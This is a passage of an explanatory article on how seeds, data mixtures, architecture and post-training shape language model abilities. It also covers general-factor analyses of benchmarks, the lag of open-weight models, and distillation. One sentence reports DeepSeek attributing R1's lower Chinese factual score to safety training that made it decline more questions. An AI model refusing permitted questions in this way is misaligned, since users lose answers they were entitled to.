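If scores on each of ten tests have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.63 points when the tests are uncorrelated and 1.48 points when their correlation is 0.5. So an average hides bad luck that affects particular skills, but it doesn't hide an accident that damages the whole model, such as the jumps in error that produced the outliers in *PolyPythias*.

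The same three runs of Yamaguchi and colleagues were only 1.6 points apart over the whole grammar test, but they differed more on some parts of it. One part concerns words like "ever", which fits into "nobody has ever left" but not into "somebody has ever left". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The runs scored 58.5%, 66.1% and 66.5% on this part. On sentences with quantifiers such as "every" and "at least", they scored 77.8%, 72.4% and 79.3%, so the second run did worst there, while the first had done worst on "ever".

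Most single abilities vary less than that. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn certain grammatical constructions, compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of a construction and an experimental set-up. It converted accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1 that shrinks differences near the level of guessing. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, which is about one percentage point for a model well above guessing. But one combination in ten had a gap of at least 0.160, or about eight points, and this minority raised the mean gap to three times the median.

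In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained a hundred copies of BERT, an early pretrained transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights, so they differed only because of this short final stage of training. On new sentence pairs like those used in training, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but don't follow from each other, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

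Few training examples penalized a model for assuming that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, so a model that ignored word order could do as well in training as one that used it. Which kind a run produced depended on chance. Runs disagree about rare words for a similar reason, since each run sees few examples that would correct its errors. In another case, described by Allen-Zhu, the data contains one-step and three-step problems but no two-step ones, and a model may or may not happen to learn the three-step method. Seeds matter most where the training data doesn't determine what a model learns, and standard tests mostly consist of cases the data covers well.

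### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Sometimes the runs fall into two groups, one that can do a task and one that can't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, with few runs in between. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 40 points, though no run scores close to 50%.

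Models with a single layer never learned a method that worked on longer numbers, however wide they were and even when they added shorter numbers perfectly. With three or more layers, some runs succeeded, and the share that did rose gradually with size. This gradual rise can look like a sudden breakthrough to someone who trains only one model at each size. If the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, the average barely changes, but the most common result switches from failure to success.

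Some apparent breakthroughs come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to an answer with 39 correct digits if any other digit is wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the probability each model gave to the correct digits, which can vary smoothly, and the runs still formed two clusters.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers used an approximation. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion weights, with random numbers, and then trained the whole model further. They did this 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from the MMLU exam set. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the scores near 0% reflected an inability to answer in the required format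 more than a lack of knowledge. The random numbers thus affected whether a model learned the format, but all 80 models learned it when exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, and all 80 copies of a model three times as large learned it at 10%.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the *PolyPythias* models on a simple repetition task. If a text contains the digits from 1 to 9 and then the same digits again up to 8, the model should predict "9". Some of the smaller models never learned this, depending on the random seed. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training, and the larger ones usually learned it earlier.

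In each run the ability appeared abruptly, when several attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) began to attend to the right tokens. One head tracked the preceding token and another copied what had followed the earlier "8". The researchers took the last version saved before a model could do the task and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the next version. Most of the missing ability appeared immediately, because the earlier version lacked only the right attention patterns and could already do the rest of the task.

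These tests counted a task as solved if the model's most likely next token was correct on one particular prompt. This is a narrow definition of an ability, but further tests with more prompts gave similar results. To study the cause under simpler conditions, the researchers trained small transformers to compute each output bit from three of 16 input bits. Networks trained with different seeds learned the sets of three in different orders and at different times. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct bits, the networks learned the task almost immediately. The architecture was therefore capable of the task, and the networks differed in how long they took to find the right pattern.

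### What survives from the start of training

Averaging the predictions of models that differ only in their random seed can reduce error, which would not happen if the models had all learned exactly the same things. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on a small body of text, 200 million tokens, and fitted curves to estimate how far the prediction error could fall. For a single model, the estimated limit was 3.43, however large the model became. For an average of many models with 300 million weights each, differing only in their seed, it was 3.34, and averaging just three such models was enough to get below 3.43.

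Changing either the starting weights or the data order gave most of this benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest, following earlier theoretical work, that text often contains several clues to the same answer and that each trained model tends to use only some of them. They also distilled eight models into one with 300 million weights, which kept 83% of the improvement. So a single network of that size could hold most of what the eight had learned between them, though ordinary training hadn't produced one that did. The benefit may be smaller for models trained on far more text with less repetition.

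How much the starting weights matter also depends on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) trained image-recognition networks of the same design from random weights of different average sizes. With a simple method that adjusts the weights in small steps, accuracy on new images was 85.0% for the smallest starting weights and 58.6% for the largest, although every one of these networks labeled more than 99.5% of its training images correctly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly narrowed the gap.

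Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap to 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of the simple method, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, eliminated the gap and reached 94.2%. The experiment used small image networks and varied the size of the starting weights, not the seed. Still, it shows that the training pipeline can determine whether the same design is very sensitive to its starting point or not sensitive at all.

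Starting weights can also come from earlier training. Before some of their runs, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the network for 500 steps on sequences of nested brackets, using about a twentieth as much data as the main training. This raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three seeds. The gain was several times the spread between seeds, even though the sequences contained no facts or words. Training first on removing duplicates from lists of numbers instead lowered the average by 7.8 points with the same main data, although the effect fluctuated a lot during training.

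### Changing the data

The main experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues also let us directly compare the effects of seeds and data. They trained their 3-billion-weight design on four mixtures of text, using 21 billion tokens and the same settings each time. One mixture, C4, consists entirely of web pages. The other three, from the Marin, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 projects, add computer code and mathematics in different amounts, and the Olmo 3 mixture also contains many academic documents. The table gives scores on three of the same ten tests and the average over all ten, which the researchers sorted into four equally weighted groups.

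| Training data | Average | Easy science questions | Physical common sense | Plausible continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 54.3 | 60.5 | 69.8 | 47.4 |
| SmolLM3 | 52.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 44.9 |
| C4 | 48.2 | 41.4 | 71.3 | 48.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 42.8 | 39.2 | 64.4 | 35.2 |

The best and worst averages are 11.5 points apart across the data mixtures, compared with half a point across seeds. The standard deviation is 4.4 points across the mixtures and about 0.25 across the seeds, so the choice of data accounts for nearly all the variance in this small population. The 11.5-point gap is also larger than the 2.7 points that separated the four architectures Bae and colleagues trained on equal data, although they used different tests and a smaller model.

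The training data affected which tasks the models did well on, as well as their overall level of ability. The model trained on C4 had the best scores of the four on physical common sense and plausible continuations, but was about 20 points behind the SmolLM3 model on science questions. Someone who compared these two models without knowing how they were trained might easily conclude that they had different architectures.

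Each mixture except Marin had only one run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, though seed noise of the size seen with Marin couldn't explain them. The Olmo 3 mixture may have scored low because its creators designed it for runs of trillions of tokens, and 21 billion may be too few to benefit from it. The effect of network size also depended on the data. In runs of this length, a larger network didn't help with the Olmo 3 mixture, where the averages, computed in the same way, were 42.5 at 500 million weights, 43.7 at 1 billion and 42.8 at 3 billion. With Marin, they rose from 47.2 to 50.7 and 54.3.

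Training on more data can make up for lower data quality. In longer runs, the C4 model took 84 billion tokens to reach an average score of 55.9, which the Marin model had matched after 21 billion. Their strengths still differed, since the C4 model scored only 53.5% on the easy science questions even after 84 billion tokens.

Researchers have systematically compared models that share a design but were trained on different data. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues fixed the model designs and the training code and invited other teams to compete on the choice of data alone. *DataDecide* (2025), by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, trained models on 25 datasets at a range of sizes up to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds. When one dataset gave better results than another at 150 million weights, it was also better at 1 billion about 80% of the time. The advantage of good data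 therefore mostly persists as models grow, at least over this range.

### Two developers with nearly the same design

Companies rarely publish enough detail to compare two large models with the same design, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are close to such a pair. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Moonshot AI, also Chinese, based its model on that design and listed the changes in *Kimi K2* (2025). Both models are mixture-of-experts transformers with 61 layers and the same kind of attention. Most of their layers contain hundreds of separate blocks, called experts, and select eight of them for each token.

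However, their configurations aren't identical. The table lists the main differences, then the scores Moonshot AI measured for the two base models before any post-training.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in total | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights used for each token | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 64 |
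| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 50.5 | 48.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 26.5 | 35.3 |
| EvalPlus (short programs) | 65.6 | 80.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained with almost the same amount of compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations respectively. These estimates use a common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each weight in use. The difference in the models' scores depended on the benchmark. They were less than a point apart on MMLU, and Kimi K2 was slightly behind on graduate science but led by almost 15 points on programming.

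The comparison can't show which difference mattered. Kimi K2 has more experts and so more room to store facts, which might explain its lead on SimpleQA. But its developers also used a different method for updating the weights and different training data, including many passages that a language model had rephrased so that Kimi K2 could learn the same facts from varied texts. In a smaller test, rephrasing raised the SimpleQA score from about 24% to 29% without any change to the architecture. Moonshot AI also ran the comparison itself, so its choice of tests and prompts may have favoured its own model.

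### Post-training one base model

Post-training can change a model's scores by tens of points, even though the model's weights already contain most of its knowledge beforehand. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek gave the base model of DeepSeek-V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

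DeepSeek also released two finished models built on that base, a general assistant called DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which it trained to reason at length before answering. The two models therefore had the same architecture, size and pretraining data. R1 scored higher than V3 on the AIME (79.8% against 39.2%), on graduate science questions (71.5% against 59.1%) and, by a smaller margin, on MMLU (90.8% against 88.5%). It scored lower on a test of following precise instructions (83.3% against 86.1%) and on a set of factual questions in Chinese (63.7% against 68.0%). DeepSeek attributed the lower score on the Chinese questions mainly to safety training that made R1 decline more of them.

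So post-training changed the model's relative strengths as well as its overall level. It helped most with long problems whose answers a program can check, and little with exam knowledge that the base model already had. Part of the gain comes from extra compute rather than better weights, since R1 writes much longer answers. A base model can also score low partly because it can't present an answer properly, as in the experiment where Qwen models scored near zero on multiple-choice questions until they learned the format.

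Small gains from post-training are harder to interpret. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that used a benchmark of 1,000 questions to compare recipes for further training. The team repeated one recipe with different seeds, changing only the starting values of a small set of added weights and the order of the examples. The choice of questions alone gave an uncertainty of 3.4 points either way, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. Many of the differences the team had previously reported between recipes were smaller than the variation between runs. A gain of three or four points may therefore be luck, though a gain of 40 points is too large for this variation to explain.

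### The sizes of the effects

The figures from Yamaguchi and colleagues can be compared with one another because they come from one architecture and one set of tests. The figure for longer training is slightly less comparable because it uses single points late in training instead of averages. The other rows come from different models, tests and kinds of change, and the largest figures are for skills that researchers picked because they expected trouble. Entries without a plus or minus sign show the gap between the highest and lowest score, which tends to widen as more runs or datasets are compared.

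| What changed | What the score measures | Difference in points | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 3 runs (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Average of ten tests | 0.5 | Yes |
| Bracket exercise before training (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Average of ten tests | +1.7 to +1.9 | Yes |
| Six times as many weights, Marin data (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Average of ten tests | +7.1 | Yes |
| Data mixture, 4 mixtures (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Average of ten tests | 11.5 | Yes |
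| Nearly five times as many tokens, Marin data (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Average of ten tests | +8.7 | Nearly |
| Seed, 8 runs (Allen-Zhu) | Single benchmarks | 2 to 4 | No |
| Seed, 3 runs (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Grammar of words like "ever" | 8.0 | No |
| Seed in final training, 100 runs (McCoy and colleagues) | Sentences with swapped nouns | 66.2 | No |
| Size of starting weights (Das and colleagues) | Image recognition | 0 to 26.5, depending on the training method | No |
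| Developer, similar design (Kimi K2 minus DeepSeek-V3) | Five single benchmarks | −2.4 to +14.7 | No |
| Post-training, same base model (DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3) | Five single benchmarks | −4.3 to +40.6 | No |

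## Whether models from different developers have the same levels and profiles of ability

Controlled experiments show that one architecture can produce very different models. But developers don't choose their data, compute and training methods at random, so the models they release could still be similar. Test scores suggest that the leading models have similar levels of ability at any one time, though their strengths differ. The reason their levels are similar matters for forecasting how soon one developer's new capability will appear in another's models.

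### Finding a general factor

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a large table of test scores with a few combined scores that account for most of the differences. This small table has invented scores:

| Model | Released | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2023 | 45 | 35 |
| T | 2023 | 35 | 45 |
| U | 2026 | 85 | 75 |
| V | 2026 | 75 | 85 |

The average on each test is 60, and subtracting it leaves S, for example, with −15 and −25. The first component is the weighted sum of the two results that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights could increase the variance without limit. Here the best weights are equal, about 0.71 each, so the first component measures how well a model does overall. Its variance is 800. The second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, and in this table it is the difference between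 the two results, with a variance of 50. The first component therefore accounts for 800/850, or 94%, of the total variance.

When the first component has positive weights on every test and accounts for much of the variance, it is a general factor, like *g* in humans. If *K* tests have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The correlation in the table is 0.88, which again gives 94%. The share also depends on the number of tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 75% for two tests and about 53% for twenty, so a higher percentage in one study than another doesn't necessarily mean the abilities are more closely related.

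### What the studies found

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the test results behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance. The tests that contributed most to it had similar positive weights and included graduate-level science, programming, competition mathematics and games.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, and negative weights on understanding video and on very hard mathematics. A colleague of the researcher recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Noise would be unlikely to sort the models by developer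 so neatly, so this difference in profile is probably real, though small.

Many models had no score on some of the tests. The researcher estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models, which may have made the results look more orderly than they are.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as useful for predicting its rank on a programming test as on another mathematics test.

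Other researchers have found a stronger general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his core tests. One component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer also cites a study of 591 models on 12 tests, in which Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement instead of intelligence, because they saw little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge.

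*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. But Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that omit relevant abilities. For instance, a test set without agentic tasks could not have shown what distinguishes Claude.

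### The effect of release dates

In the invented table, the general factor comes entirely from the release dates. Both 2023 models average 40 and both 2026 models average 80. Within either year, the model that is better at arithmetic is worse at translation by the same amount. Someone who analysed only the 2026 models would find no general factor.

Epoch AI points out that, in real data, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tests. Krakauer's general score also rises steadily with release date, from Llama 2 in July 2023 to the first reasoning models in late 2024. A high correlation across several years may mean only that developers improved their models on every kind of task over that time.

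Krakauer partly removes this effect by analysing four periods separately, with four tests covering exam questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
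| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest when developers were mostly building larger models, and weakened when some began training models to reason at length. The reasoning models gained most on hard mathematics and science.

The samples are too small to confirm this, as he acknowledges. With only four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever their scores are, and with three models, at least half. The later correlations may also be lower because the older tests had become too easy. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Still, the tests correlated strongly among the eight models from a single year, so release dates probably don't explain the whole general factor.

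### Models released in the same month

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to compare levels at one date. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the same calculation estimates all three from the test results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

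In April 2026, six developers released major models within 17 days. Epoch AI gave them these scores in a table published the following month:

| Model | Developer | Release in April 2026 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 | 158.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Alibaba | 20 | 150.2 |
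| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 | 149.9 |

The three American models are within about 3 points of one another, and all six are within about 8. The uncertainty ranges overlap for every pair. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8-point spread equals about seven months of progress.

An 8-point gap can still be noticeable in use. Epoch's example benchmarks include WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If one model is 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty and another is 4 points below, the formula predicts that they will score 58% and 42% on WeirdML, or 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI.

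The spread is small partly because the table compares each company's main models and leaves out developers that have fallen far behind. In March 2026 OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5.4, whose scores ranged from 146.2 for the smallest to 157.7 for the most expensive. That range is wider than the one across the six companies' main models.

The index gives each model a single number, so it can't show whether two models have the same profile. Individual tests show that models of similar level can have different strengths. Moonshot AI compared its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with competitors on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results: Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. If models differed only in level and the tests were free of noise, each count would be 0 or 35. Noise accounts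 for some of the mixture, and Moonshot chose the tests, but the 19 to 16 split with GPT-5.6 Sol fits two models with about the same level and different profiles.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 text versions of the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests, first with eight possible answers and then with none. When the options were removed, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast from 69% to 55.5%. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning for Claude and Grok because it used up their output limits, so the comparison between companies wasn't made under equal conditions. But this doesn't explain why the change of format helped one model and hurt the other two.

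### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a general factor exists. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities that require separate work, but these improve together because customers want all of them and developers have the resources to work on them all.

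Suppose a company spends a year improving its model's programming. If the deep explanation is correct, the model should also get better at law and medicine. If the contingent explanation is correct, it will improve in those fields only if the company works on them too. A company that works on every field will see the same rise in scores under either explanation.

The Epoch analysis describes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries also supports this explanation, since they would need less of it if skills transferred freely. But this evidence is weak too, because specialised training might also improve other skills.

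A better test is to change the training for one skill and measure the others. For example, training DeepSeek-R1 on problems with checkable answers improved several kinds of reasoning but not every skill.

Another proposed test is to give models something unusual that wasn't in their training data. If their scores on it follow the general factor, that favours the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and tests that the best models fail tend to attract more attention, which could distort the evidence.

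Haznitrama and colleagues' tests come close to this proposal, since they are adapted from tests of human patients and few developers are likely to have trained for them. Scores correlated positively with those on standard benchmarks, but the tests also measured something distinct. When ten models searched for hidden tokens in a grid of boxes shown as images, their scores ranged from 0 to 1, the full scale. These results suggest that general ability extends to unfamiliar tasks, but that models can still differ widely where developers have not made a special effort. The ten models also differed in size and age, so the gaps don't reflect differences in profile alone.

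On either explanation, an architecture that all the models share can't account for the differences in their scores. The general factor could still depend on that architecture, if transformers are unusually good at learning many skills together.

### How soon others match a leader

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

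These figures overstate how quickly other companies catch up, because some of the new leaders came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI made four of the first five reasoning models on Epoch AI's list of record holders. Some leads are also too small to mean much. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026, it scored 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that in November 2026 the top two models were again from Anthropic and OpenAI.

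Researchers have measured the delay more carefully for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had earlier measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between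 January and September 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall but four in cyber, another sign that the models' profiles differ.

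Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent results from a furniture assembly test and a cyber index. The table lists the estimates in order of publication.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long cyberattack, GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
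| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the estimates use different tests. The cyber lag fell in AISI's measurements, but Epoch's later figure is higher. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, released in August, was the best open-weight model in Epoch's October analysis. A lag of six or seven months puts it about level with closed models from January or February, so it had apparently not matched the April jump.

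The estimates are also of little use for predicting how long open-weight models will take to match today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. By this definition GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and a lag defined this way doesn't indicate when an open-weight model would reach that score.

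The difference also matters in Epoch's data, where the four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a similar gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Benchmarks may also understate the gap. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing. When Epoch tested AI models on its staff's work in November 2026, neither of the two highest-ranked models met its standard for employees.

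### Why the models are so close

At least seven causes could keep competing models close together. They make different predictions about when a second developer will have a new capability.

| Main cause | When a second developer gets the capability |
|---|---|
| Shared architecture | At no particular time, since the design permits the capability but doesn't produce it |
| Overlapping data | Soon if the capability comes from public text, later if the leader collected special data |
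| Published methods | After publication, plus the time needed to make the method work and train a model |
| Staff who move | After people who know the method change employers, even if it stays unpublished |
| Similar compute | At about the same time for companies with similar budgets, later for the rest |
| Common targets | Soon if many customers want it or a popular benchmark measures it, perhaps never otherwise |
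| Distillation | Within months of the leader making its model available, but not while it is kept private |

A shared architecture explains little of the similarity in ability, since models with the same design can still differ greatly. But it may strengthen other causes, such as the copying of training methods. A method that succeeds on one large transformer is likely to work on another, so a competitor can use it without redesigning its own model.

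Overlapping training data is a plausible reason for similar profiles of ability. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that changing the mixture of training text altered a model's average score and which tasks it did well on. Krakauer also notes that shared internet text could produce correlations between abilities without any common mechanism. But companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps.

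Similar compute can help explain why the richest companies' models stay close in ability. According to Epoch AI's November figures, spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But similar compute can't explain why smaller developers' models score nearly as high. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training, while GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, scored 150.0 after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 scored only 147.4 after perhaps 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for compute alone to account for these scores.

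Copying better explains such cases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors produced their own within months, some with much less training compute. Similarly, within seven months and with few public details to guide it, a small academic team came fairly close to the performance of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

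Even so, copying takes time. If a new training run lasts three months, a competitor that understood the method immediately would still be three months late. Researchers also move both to and from the leading companies, which can read the papers of smaller ones, so these exchanges don't always favour the company that is behind. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company moves ahead with a new method, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

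Developers that are behind can catch up more directly through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen models on about 800,000 examples produced by R1. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights then scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5%. The Qwen models lack R1's hundreds of experts, so the abilities passed between models with different configurations. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, trained the same way, scored only 28.9% on the AIME.

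Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one group sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to reproduce its abilities. These accusations come from competitors and don't show how much the accused companies gained.

Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several times, but probably not ten times. The reduction can be much larger for a single skill. Distilled models may therefore be closer to the leading model on popular tests than on other work. Developers also still need to train models by trial and error on many kinds of task, using their own compute and training environments.

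Developers' goals help to explain both the similarities between models and the exceptions. Most developers want their models to write programs, answer scientific questions and operate computers, and they publish scores on many of the same tests. Anthropic gave more priority to agentic programming, and its models developed a recognisable profile of abilities. If shared goals are the main cause of the similarities, models should be less alike on tasks that few developers care about. The wide range of scores on the hidden-token task fits this prediction, but a fair test would need models of the same size and date.

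These causes can act together, so a forecaster should ask what produced the new capability. GPT-4 required a great deal of compute for its time, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open-weight model took more than a year to match it. The same analysis found that the first strong open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after o1-preview, the early version of o1, though it did not fully catch up at that point. It came so soon because competitors could apply the new method to base models they already had.

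Improvements in post-training can spread faster still. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. A competitor with a good base model might therefore need only a few months to reproduce a capability that comes from post-training, if it knows the method or can train on the leader's outputs. If the capability depends on a much larger pretraining run or on private data, and the leader doesn't release the model, the lag will probably be longer than the general four months.

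## Whether separately trained models share representations and errors

Two models with the same test score may still work in different ways, so researchers have also compared models' internal activity and wrong answers. Both are more alike than chance would produce, and some people take this as evidence that large models are all becoming the same. But the size of the effect means little without a baseline, because an untrained network or a badly written test question can also produce a lot of similarity.

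### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even if they have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are both shadows of the dog. If the hypothesis is right, a network that learns only from photographs and one that learns only from text will both end up with a model of the world that produced the photographs and text.

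The main evidence comes from captioned pictures. Researchers give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, then check whether pictures with similar representations in the image model have captions with similar representations in the language model. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched the image models better.

Researchers have attributed this convergence to shared training data, scale and similar training objectives. Models trained on overlapping data are exposed to the same regularities, and larger models can learn more of them. Almost any knowledge that narrows down the possibilities helps a model predict a missing word or piece of an image. If these explanations are enough, models don't need a shared architecture to develop shared representations.

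### Two ways to measure similarity

The following table gives invented positions for six inputs in two very simple models, which encode each input as a single number.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 |
| Car | 10 | 0 |
| Lorry | 11 | 1 |
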